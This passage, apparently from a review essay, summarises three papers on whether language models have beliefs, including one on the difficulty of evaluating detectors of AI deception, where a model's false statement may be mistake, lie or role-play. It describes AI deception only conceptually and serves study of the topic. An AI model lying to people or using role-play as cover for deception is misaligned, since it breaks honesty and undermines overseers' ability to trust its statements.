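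*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. According to the paper, this definition is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a small change in the prompt can change what a model appears to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model says something false, it may be mistaken, lying or playing a role, and we have to decide which before we can write B_a φ. Claude's multiple-choice results raise a similar difficulty, since the belief we would ascribe to Claude depends on how we ask.

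Some philosophers set a stricter condition, that the agent must also have an internal structure representing what it believes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the structures that models use in false-belief tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of components detects that a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The same mechanism helps the model answer questions about outdated photographs, such as one that still shows the marble in the basket after Anne has moved it, so it isn't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms used only for beliefs. Their result is about how the model represents Sally's belief, which a model could do well without having stable beliefs of its own.

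*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests the predictive definition directly, by checking whether beliefs elicited from a model predict its decisions. It concludes that ascribing beliefs to models can be a useful way to describe them, but allows that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models believe anything. The paper tests only single decisions. An agent that negotiates or shares work with others has to act on the same beliefs over many turns, a case the paper leaves to future work.
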